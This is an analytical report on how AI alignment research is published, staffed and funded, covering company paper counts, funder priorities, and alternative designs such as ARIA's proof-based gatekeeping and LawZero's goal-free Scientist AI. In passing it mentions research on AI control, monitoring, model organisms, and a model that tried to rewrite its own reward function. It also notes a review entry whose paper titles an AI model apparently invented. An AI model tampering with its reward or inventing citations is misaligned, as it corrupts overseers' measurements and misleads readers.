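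Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic might keep working on model organisms against its apparent interests, but OpenAI's work is harder to reconcile with their analysis. They may have underestimated how useful the research would be, since a company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to know whether a small amount of bad data can make a model behave badly in general. Another possible explanation is that researchers found the results exciting and could get them quickly.

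Multi-agent safety is harder to judge because the original count of zero was partly a result of the search method. DeepMind had already built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, but the search missed it for reasons such as a title without the right keywords. Arb Research's later list has the same problem. It names 14 outputs under Google DeepMind, none of them about multi-agent safety, but elsewhere it includes *Virtual Agent Economies*, whose lead author, Nenad Tomašev, works at DeepMind. It also names DeepMind as a funder of four of its six multi-agent agendas. So at least one company was more interested in the subject than a count of its official safety papers would suggest, as Delaney and colleagues had suspected.

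They were right about safety by design. The *Guaranteed-Safe AI* agenda aims for quantitative guarantees that an AI system's outputs are safe. The review's page on it lists a government research agency, nonprofits and academics, but no frontier company. Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that understands the world but has no goals of its own, also has no frontier company among its funders.

The prediction about control also held up. Delaney and colleagues had said that companies would take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising. Redwood Research, an outside nonprofit, wrote the paper that gave the approach its name, and Arb Research found 22 outputs on control and named all three companies among those involved.

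Companies took up a supposedly unattractive topic that they could study by training an existing model, and mostly ignored the one that would have required a different kind of system. Critics of the inevitability narrative would predict this, but the relative ease of experimenting on existing models would explain it equally well.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) adds work from 35 labs and other individual authors to an existing collection of safety papers. Its sources include Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also the Forecasting Research Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. A total from this mix can't be compared with the 80 papers. A proper test for 2026 would have to reuse Delaney and colleagues' categories and search rules, preferably with a broader set of keywords.

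### Research on products in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger collection and found a different gap. The collection comprised 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

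Corporate safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias and other problems with products already in use declined. Only 4% of all corporate generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) covered high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, compared with 6% of all academic generative AI papers. These figures are weighted by authorship, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

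The true share is probably higher, because Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words. The medical category, for example, used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could easily miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The comparison between companies and universities is more reliable, because the same search should miss papers from both.

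| Subject | Academic papers | Corporate papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |

Universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but about six times as many on misinformation and medicine. The companies published nearly as many as universities on accuracy. Accuracy research helps a company improve its product, since a chatbot that invents facts is less useful to customers. A study of how the same chatbot spreads misinformation mostly creates legal and political trouble for its maker. This difference is some of the best evidence in the publication counts that commercial usefulness influences what companies publish.

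Limited access to data can explain part of the gap in academic research on harms from products in use, but not the gap in corporate research. Companies can see how people use their products and what goes wrong, while outside researchers have to rely on news reports and occasional releases of chat logs. If access were the main obstacle, companies would publish the most on these harms. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies hold back because detailed logs could be used against them in court.

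They also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, meaning a focus on unlikely but catastrophic outcomes that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They trace this ideology through the intellectual history of alignment research but don't test whether researchers who hold it choose different topics. Fearing extinction is also different from believing that AI progress is inevitable.

The gap that Strauss and colleagues found is poor evidence about inevitability narratives. A company could close it by studying how its chatbot affects patients, and still never consider building another kind of AI. Belief in inevitability might even encourage such studies, since someone who thinks nobody can stop a technology has a good reason to study how people use it. A provably safe system might also reach the market without anyone studying its effects on patients.

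*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found another division, between AI safety and AI ethics research. In a network built from 6,442 conference papers, about 83% of connections stay within one of the two communities. Any count of alignment research depends on where the person counting draws this line. Researchers who ask whether a system should be built at all may publish that work as ethics, in which case a count of safety papers won't include it.

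### Staffing across the wider field

Arb Research covers universities, nonprofits and independent researchers as well as companies. It estimates how many people, counted as full-time staff, work on many of the roughly 70 research agendas it lists, and the ranges are wide.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | Outputs listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative alignment (adjusting a model's behavior by training or prompting it) | More than 500 | Several sub-agendas |
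| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |
| Capability evaluations | More than 100 | 34 |
| Attacking models to find faults | More than 100 | 57 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 | 17 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 | 12 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 | 12 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1–5 | 6 |

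Arb Research groups Guaranteed-Safe AI, Scientist AI and brain-like AI safety as "safety by construction". The three have an estimated 12 to 115 or so people in total, and even the upper figure is less than a quarter of the estimate for iterative alignment alone. Some theoretical agendas might also lead to different kinds of AI, but most of those with an estimate have ten people or fewer.

The review also summarizes the reasoning behind each agenda. Iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that language models don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI, and that progress will be fairly smooth. These assumptions combine a forecast about scaling with a good deal of optimism about alignment, but don't include the claim that nobody could stop AI. One agenda on corrigibility (getting AI to accept correction), however, assumes that companies will probably build AGI with something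 like current methods. Arb Research also labels agendas by the problems they might solve, and only a handful have the label for somebody else deploying unsafe superintelligence first. Most technical researchers may leave the race for others to address, but the review omits policy research, where people are more likely to work on it.

The review also leaves out most work on "capability restraint", or limiting what AI systems can do. That is a serious omission for anyone studying inevitability narratives, because someone who rejected the narrative might choose to do that research. The review describes itself as shallow because each entry received only about two hours of work. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, paid for it and also funds many of the agendas it describes. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the entry on the company's work linked to three real papers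 but gave all of them titles that an AI model seemed to have invented. The entry now has the correct titles.

The number of outputs is a poor guide to the field's growth. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but its *Methodology* page estimates that the field grows only about 20% a year. Most of the latest increase must therefore have come from a more thorough search.

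Estimates of staff numbers vary just as much with the definition. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that counts people at organizations focused on AI safety, puts the whole technical field at about 600, though a commenter thought it had missed dozens of organizations. Arb Research finds more than 500 in iterative alignment alone because it includes the company teams that train models to follow instructions. Whether those teams do alignment research or product development is partly subjective, and the answer greatly changes the apparent share of alternatives.

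### What the counts can show about causes

All of these counts show few people working on alternative development paths. That result probably doesn't depend on the details of the method, although classifying a single paper differently can change the size of a small category a lot. Delaney and colleagues noted, for example, that research on a model that tried to rewrite its own reward function fits both power-seeking and model organisms. Moving one such paper would have doubled the model organisms category.

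Unpublished work is a bigger problem. A company may keep a technique secret because publishing it would help competitors or, especially in robustness research, attackers. Strauss and colleagues found that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company wanted to protect its commercial position. A drop in published papers on a topic may therefore mean that the topic became more valuable. Unpublished work on safety by design is probably rarer, since it is less useful for products, but we can't confirm this by counting papers.

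The counts are some evidence that commercial usefulness isn't the only reason researchers study current models, since universities and nonprofits also publish heavily on them without having anything to sell. Arb Research lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, and describes the funders of this work as roughly everyone. Commercial usefulness may explain why companies do so much work on human feedback, but it doesn't explain why independent researchers study the internals of language models.

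Access to models is a better explanation for that. Delaney and colleagues' count had no separate category for monitoring written reasoning, and it ended before models that reason at length in text became common. About a year later, the field had 17 listed outputs. Researchers quickly took up the new kind of system, and they didn't have to change their minds about whether AI progress was inevitable to do so. They also shift away from topics that disappoint them. In 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for one of its main techniques and gave it lower priority.

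Expectations also mattered in at least one case. Delaney and colleagues report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has no product to sell, moved away from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and agency are, because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. That belief is about speed, not about whether anyone can stop AI.

Publication records could support a sharper test, because researchers often move between universities and company labs. If they change topic soon after joining a company, the cause is probably the employer's incentives or the access it offers, whereas if they keep the same topic, their skills or beliefs matter more. Some people change jobs in order to change topic, so the test would also need a survey of researchers before they move, including a question on whether governments could slow AI. AE Studio's survey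 wouldn't work because its anonymous responses can't be matched to papers.

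## Which alignment research gets funded

Funders pay for research before it is done and often have to tell applicants what they want and why, so their records can reveal reasons that a count of finished papers can't. In the worked example, a large funder was also best placed to influence many researchers at once. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the obvious candidate because it has long been the field's biggest funder.

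### The $28 million of 2024

In late 2024, an outsider spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's public grants database and counted $28 million for technical AI safety that year. About $19 million (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks, leaving about $9 million for interpretability, robustness, theory and everything else. Excluding evaluations, the total had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

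These figures are rough. The outsider classified most grants by title alone. The count was made with two months of the year left and missed some grants that Open Philanthropy had approved but not yet posted, so it overstates the fall since 2022. It also left out a separate program that paid for much of the field's training and recruitment. In Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its president, Emily Oehlsen, puts the 2024 total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million, six times the outsider's figure.

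The large share for evaluations came mostly from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models, so a different call that year would have produced a different share. The outsider worried that evaluations would detect dangerous AI once it had arrived but wouldn't stop anyone from building it. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that alarming results could persuade people to put more effort into safeguards. Evaluations also help people who want to slow AI down, because a government would need evidence of danger to justify a halt. The large share is therefore weak evidence of whether the funder thought AI was unstoppable.

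Open Philanthropy had a more mundane explanation for giving so little. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote before the 2025 call that the program had too few grantmakers and had struggled to hire technical ones. His team had also looked for opportunities it was missing and was surprised by how few "excellent, shovel-ready" projects it found. The first section listed this shortage of people as a rival explanation. A general shortage would reduce total funding, but it would explain why most of the money went to research on current models only if the shortage were worse for the alternatives.

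### What the 2025 call asked for

Open Philanthropy's next call for proposals gives some evidence that it was. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* describes 21 areas of technical research in detail. A star marks the funder's seven favorites, and a dagger marks three areas where it set a high bar and encouraged applicants to choose something else. Grouped by subject, the areas look like this:

| Subject | Areas | Starred | High bar |
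| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provoking, testing and containing misbehavior | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Looking inside models | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Training methods that remove bad behavior or dangerous knowledge | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory of how neural networks learn | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Models that do more of their reasoning in readable text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| More transparent architectures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
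| New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows contain 17 areas that take today's kind of model as given. The fifth is borderline. Its goal is small language models that can do little in a single step and have to write out their thinking, which would change how people build models but not the kind of model they build. The last three rows aren't tied to current models and are the only three with daggers.

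Even these three areas stayed fairly close to the current way of building AI. A proposal for a more transparent architecture had to produce a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which is very small. The conceptual area included nearcasting of the kind Karnofsky did for Magma. Only the moonshots allowed an entirely different way of building AI.

Open Philanthropy explained why it marked three areas with daggers. It said that transparent architectures and conceptual work had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to" their tractability, and that moonshots had failed to make clear progress. It added that in all three areas it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from useless ones. These reasons match two of the rival explanations, tractability and a shortage of qualified people. Open Philanthropy did not give as a reason that nobody can slow AI down.

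One of Open Philanthropy's criteria for moonshots comes close to the inevitability claim that no other design can compete with scaled models. It preferred moonshots with some chance of matching the performance of current language models for a given amount of computing power, and said past moonshots had done worst on this criterion. A funder who expected governments to hold back frontier systems would have less reason to care about it, since a less efficient design could still succeed if nobody were allowed to build the more efficient one. But the criterion was optional, and Open Philanthropy said it would also consider ideas that were less efficient than current methods.

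In the call, Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its other research areas might not be enough. It wrote that it was "extremely far from certain" that current research directions would make superintelligent AI safe, and that they might rest on wrong or confused assumptions. It offered planning grants of three to six months to people who wanted to develop new approaches. So the funder had noticed the gap that critics complain about, but it still told most applicants to work on other areas. The number of applications and awards in each area would help to show why. If good moonshot proposals were rejected, the high bar was limiting this research, whereas if hardly any came in, there was a real shortage of proposals.

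### The price of changing direction

A high bar can itself produce a shortage, because it takes a lot of money to persuade researchers to change subject. The economist Kyle Myers estimated how much in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). The US National Institutes of Health mostly funds whatever medical researchers propose, but it also publishes calls for work on particular topics. Myers measured how similar each call was to scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. Scientists will apply to a call far from their earlier work only if the expected money makes up for the trouble of switching, so Myers could use the applications to estimate how much money they need.

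Myers found that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly took substantial funding. The targeted grants also seemed to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output may have more than made up for the added expense.

A high bar for funding can discourage researchers from moving into a new subject, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher needs to spend time worth $60,000 learning the subject before writing a credible proposal. A $400,000 grant with a 25% chance of success is worth $100,000 in expectation, so the researcher applies. If a high bar cuts the chance to 10%, the expected value falls to $40,000, and the researcher stays in their current field. The funder would have to offer $1 million to bring the expected value back to $100,000.

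Receiving few applications for an alternative is therefore weak evidence that the alternative is unpromising, or that nobody could do the work. The funding offered may have been too small or too uncertain. This creates path dependence, because the high bar keeps people away, and their absence leaves the funder without the expertise to lower it.

Myers studied medical scientists, many of whom have laboratories and decades of specialized experience. It should cost less to get alignment researchers to change subjects, since those who answered AE Studio's survey were mostly young and new to the field. A funder could save even more by reaching people before they choose a subject. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, had made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,000, by November 2026. The figures are from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest by Manifund, which also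 makes grants.

### From millions to a billion

Research funding is much less scarce than it was in 2024. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page recruiting fellows for the funder, reports that the funder's technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Its wider total, which also includes security and fieldbuilding, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

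Manifund's totals use broader definitions and include some best guesses:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biological and cyber defense, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advises large donors |
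| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Extinction risk, including ways to restrict AI |

Coefficient's share of the funding from all the funders that Manifund lists falls from about 72% in 2025 to about 54% in 2026. Both percentages are approximate because some funders give money to others on the list. Even so, Coefficient's judgment about what is tractable had a very large influence until very recently, and it remains the most important in the field.

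Nobody can repeat the 2024 count reliably for this larger sum. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database left out its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new organization, Resolution. By November, the two relevant funds listed about $287 million for 2026, less than a third of the expected total, so a breakdown by topic based on that database would omit most of the money.

The grants that Coefficient has described give a partial picture of what gets funded. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three. Both study the systems that companies are building. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, is supposed to scale up "rigorous alignment research", which could mean mathematics or careful experiments. Another $10 million will help the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute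 that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

That speed fits the shortage explanation well. A funder that had doubted its ability to judge unusual theoretical proposals moved quickly once a mathematician with an outstanding record appeared. But the grant doesn't necessarily fund an alternative development path, since mathematicians may also end up working on language models.

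Oehlsen's main reason for urgency is that she thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, partly because of rapid gains in capabilities and the rise of AI agents that write code. She doesn't claim that nobody could delay it. One team at Coefficient now plans for that short timeline, while the other AI teams plan for several possible timelines. The forecast clearly affected how much Coefficient gives and how fast, but it is less clear that it changed the mix of topics Coefficient funds.

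### Are there too few good projects?

Coefficient still reports that staff time limits it more than money does. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker there, wrote as lukeprog (2025) in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities that would make the arrival of advanced AI go better had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. His examples include policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. Neither is an alternative to scaling, so the shortage of applications extends well beyond the research that critics want.

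Coefficient Giving responded in September 2026 with Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new organizations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* offers from $200,000 for developing an idea to more than $200 million for expanding an organization. Grantmakers have listed initiatives they want to fund, and Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* also invites ideas that aren't on the list. In principle, a founder who wants to build a different kind of AI could now ask for far more money than the 2025 call suggested.

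Tailwind is modeled on the institutions that surround other dangerous industries. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* mentions aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators, and finance's auditors. These institutions take the industry's existence for granted, but some of them can stop a particular product, as when an aviation authority grounds an unsafe plane. This approach is quite different from believing that AI will take its course whatever anyone does.

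Results from two smaller funders are some evidence against the claim that there are too few projects to fund. Manifund reports that a $1 million round run by the new initiative grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the round funded only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

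These were small projects, averaging about $30,000 at grantmaking.ai, while Coefficient is looking for whole organizations. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reconciles the two observations by noting that the field has many ways to train people but few to help them start organizations. It adds that the number of would-be founders depends partly on how costly it is to try. Similarly, a shortage of research on alternatives may last only as long as funders hold back because of it.

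### Funders with something to lose

Open Philanthropy had no product to sell, yet 17 of its 21 research areas took current models as given. This is evidence that commercial usefulness isn't the whole explanation, though a donor can have a financial interest in AI without selling it.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the field's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth invested in AI. Moskovitz is the Facebook co-founder whose fortune largely funds Coefficient, and Tallinn funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of the next wave of funding will certainly come from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked as much as $40 billion a year to two IPOs. Anthropic has since gone public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that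 the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, though not all of this will go to AI safety.

Such donors would lose money if governments slowed AI, and so would the organizations they support. A crash or a halt would give researchers the time that slower approaches need, but could also take away the money to pay for them.

None of this establishes that donors' investments influence their grants. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy funding independent. The rule doesn't cover its donors' fortunes. Tallinn is the best counterexample to a simple financial explanation, since he funds efforts to restrict the industry that, if Chen is right, helps sustain his wealth.

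The OpenAI Foundation's grants will be a more direct test of whether commercial interest affects which safety research gets funded, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. If it does, a larger share of the foundation's safety grants than of Coefficient's should go to work that improves OpenAI's products. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

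Public funders have no such stake, though they sometimes share the bill with companies that do. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute leads, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects that joined it with $165,000 each for a year:

- Zhijing Jin wants to use game theory to give provable guarantees for groups of AI agents.
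- Linglong Kong is studying whether corrective training can reliably fix a model that misbehaves after release.
- Yonatan Kahn uses simulated particle physics data to investigate scaling laws and how models learn.
- Bei Jiang estimates failure rates in language models that are too low for ordinary testing to detect, nearly the same problem as one of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas.

The projects use more mathematical methods than most company research, but they mostly study today's kinds of AI. Governments and donors have also funded work on substantially different kinds, including the UK's Safeguarded AI program and the nonprofit LawZero.

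### A donor who wants speed limits

The Survival and Flourishing Fund should be a good comparison with Coefficient because Tallinn doesn't think the pace of AI progress is fixed. His listed priorities include certification for data centers, speed limits, liability laws, labeling rules, veto committees and off-switches. He also wants to support constructive work, such as AI that assists human intelligence, medical AI, safety specifications and controls built into hardware.

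These priorities differ in kind from Open Philanthropy's 21 areas mostly because they concern laws and institutions, though Coefficient also funds policy work under other programs. Medical AI might count as an alternative to general-purpose models, and safety specifications could be part of a system with proved limits, but neither is a program to replace scaling with another design. A donor who rejects inevitability has put restraint first, a priority that Katja Grace's argument for slowing AI also supports. The effect of rejecting inevitability may therefore appear in funding for restraint rather than in the heavy spending on safer kinds of AI that some critics expect.

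A funder's priorities also don't reliably predict its grants. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2–4 million through the Freedom Track of its main round, but its recommenders proposed $31.22 million. Funders that presumably disagree about whether anyone should slow AI also sometimes support the same research group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a safety fund supported by the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum among FAR.AI's backers in 2025.

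The 2026 round is a poor basis for comparing the two funders because Moskovitz joined as a second donor. He provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that recommenders proposed, and Tallinn provided the other $34.10 million. The 2025 round, with 88 grants worth $34.33 million, is a better basis because Tallinn was then the only donor. Researchers could sort those grants and Coefficient's from the same year into frontier-focused research, alternative development paths, and efforts to restrict AI. Even then, the two funders would have chosen from different sets of proposals, because applicants choose funders they expect to be sympathetic.

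Funds that ask several people to judge the same applications avoid this problem. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $45 million in its first round, had 15 confirmed evaluators by November 2026, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted. Other evaluators presumably have different views. Before seeing any applications, each evaluator could estimate the chance that governments will slow AI, and then independently record how they would divide the money. If belief in inevitability steers funding, the evaluators who think a slowdown is least likely should give the largest share of their research money to work on frontier systems.

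## Alignment research built on other kinds of AI

If frontier-focused work crowds out better ideas, some of those ideas should do well when somebody pays for them. Two alternatives have attracted substantial funding since 2024. A British agency funds mathematical proofs about how AI systems will behave, and the Canadian and German governments have promised money for a system that estimates what is true without pursuing goals. Neither has produced anything that could replace a frontier model. But their leaders have explained publicly why they changed their plans or struggled to find support, which is better evidence of how beliefs affect research than a count of papers.

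### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

One argument for funding such work relies on differential technological development, Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal to speed up technologies that protect people relative to those that endanger them. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in six years and a reliable way to control it in eight. Society could close the gap by delaying dangerous AI two years, developing control two years sooner, or doing some of each. A subsidy that speeds up both narrows the gap only by the difference between the two speedups, so one that brings control forward by three years and dangerous AI forward by one would close it exactly.

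One can accept this principle without believing that people can stop a technology. Bostrom has also argued that humanity will eventually gain every important capability within its reach, as long as research continues. Someone who agrees still has a reason to care which capability comes first. So believing that advanced AI is inevitable in the long run shouldn't by itself deter a funder from supporting safer designs. A funder would be deterred by the narrower belief that frontier systems will arrive first by a margin too large for any subsidy to close.

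### Many limited systems in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an early alternative called "Comprehensive AI Services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought people were wrong to picture advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. AI research consists of many tasks, and developers could automate them one at a time with systems that each do a bounded job. Together these systems could build a new service for almost any purpose, so the general intelligence would belong to the whole collection.

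The safety argument is that a service has little reason to scheme. A system that designs bridges, for example, receives a specification, returns a design and stops. Developers can also have separately trained systems check the design, so a deception would succeed only if several systems cooperated.

The writer Gwern Branwen had already raised the main objection in 2016, arguing that agents will outcompete tools because customers want the job done for them and because a system that chooses what to try next learns more. Events have mostly supported Branwen. Companies now sell agents that work through long tasks, and one large model does jobs that Drexler expected to be divided among many services. Drexler was right that developers would automate AI research piece by piece, and companies do run many copies of a model on separate tasks. But copies of one model share its flaws, so they check each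 other much less reliably than separately trained systems would.

Drexler offered an analysis, and no funder built a large engineering programme around it, so we can't infer much from its fate about what money would have achieved. Some of the thinking survived in the "open agency architecture" that David Dalrymple, a software engineer, outlined in 2022 and the "open agency model" that Drexler described in 2023. Both separate planning from checking and acting. Dalrymple's outline developed into the British programme.

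### Proofs about what an AI system will do

Dalrymple was also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which describes a family of designs with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

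For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe power stations, lines and demand, and the specification might forbid overloading any line. Engineers could let an untrusted AI write the control software, because they would run the software only if it passed the verifier's check.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such systems in a programme running from mid-2024 to 2027, with £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

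Proofs used to take a prohibitive amount of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years, or about two lines per working day. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, recalls in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers in an American military project, even on a manned helicopter. But the effort required rose steeply with the size of the system.

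AI can reduce this work because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the AI that wrote the proof need not be honest or even competent. In 2026 AI systems proved famous open problems in mathematics, and software checked some of those proofs in full. Verifying a large program that engineers change every week is a different task, but proofs are clearly getting easier to produce.

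Making proofs easier to produce does not make the world model correct. If ε is the proof's limit on the probability of harm when the model is right, and δ is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then the overall probability of harm is at most ε + δ. With δ at 1%, a proof with ε of 0.1% gives a limit of 1.1%, and a proof a thousand times stronger gives 1.0001%, so past a certain point better proofs hardly help. Ammann makes the related point that as verification grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

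How hard it is to build a world model depends on the AI's job. A firewall's world model covers a program, a processor and the messages that might arrive, most of which people designed. A chatbot's would have to cover what millions of users do with its advice. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* eases the requirement a little. The model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and it can overstate the possible effects where it can't be precise. But if the model allowed for everything a person might do, the verifier could approve almost nothing.

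An AI system could learn the world model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that do this while building a simplified symbolic version for the verifier to analyze. Researchers can already measure how much error some of these simplifications introduce. But the proposal is still a vision, and error measured on past experience may be a poor guide to error in situations nobody has recorded.

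ARIA has since changed course. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated team to develop AI for the proof workflow. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive "by default". ARIA moved £18 million from that work to its open-source tools for modelling and proof. It also decided that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so it put that effort into making society more resilient. It replaced most of its planned work on physical systems with cybersecurity, partly because it no longer believed that companies might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available.

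The programme began as another way to deploy powerful AI. Much of it now helps society cope with powerful AI that others will deploy anyway. World models are also easiest to write for cybersecurity, although Dalrymple gave other reasons for the choice, including faster feedback and the need for results sooner.

Its results so far are mostly groundwork. The tools are still under construction, and applications for the cybersecurity funding closed only in July 2026. The team behind one project that ARIA highlights interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and is now testing products with industrial partners. Even complete success would leave a serious objection. A proof about a firewall makes the firewall safer, but companies don't have to put their most capable agents behind a gatekeeper, and ARIA no longer expects them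 to agree to do so in time.

### A predictor without goals

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is trying to build an AI without goals, called Scientist AI. It was founded by Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. His team's paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, so an extremely intelligent system could still be safe if it had no goals and few ways to affect the world.

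The core of Scientist AI is a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. An ordinary language model also produces probabilities, but for which word comes next.

The training data have to separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that somebody said it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company announces that its product is safe, and the record is evidence only that the company said so. The Predictor must estimate whether the product is safe, as one possible explanation for the announcement. Bengio's team expects training to favor true explanations, because a single fact can account for what many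 sources wrote.

Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to be right. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so changing the world can't improve its score.

The Predictor can still give a dangerous answer to a dangerous question, so separate software acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the software gets the Predictor's estimates of the probability of harm with and without the release, and compares their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that telling a user whether a recipe for a toxin works would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 30%. The log-odds would rise from about −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of roughly 3.7. If that increase is above the designers' threshold, the software withholds the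 answer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then consider whether training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialized Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. They argue that R is tiny because causing a complicated harm takes many coordinated mistakes, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those mistakes.

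Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where serious harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments about each user. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if a single blind spot causes all the mistakes, the share is 1%. They say the theorem doesn't assume independence, and reply that such broad errors would tend to worsen the training score. That helps, but a blind spot limited to one rare kind of harm might barely affect the score.

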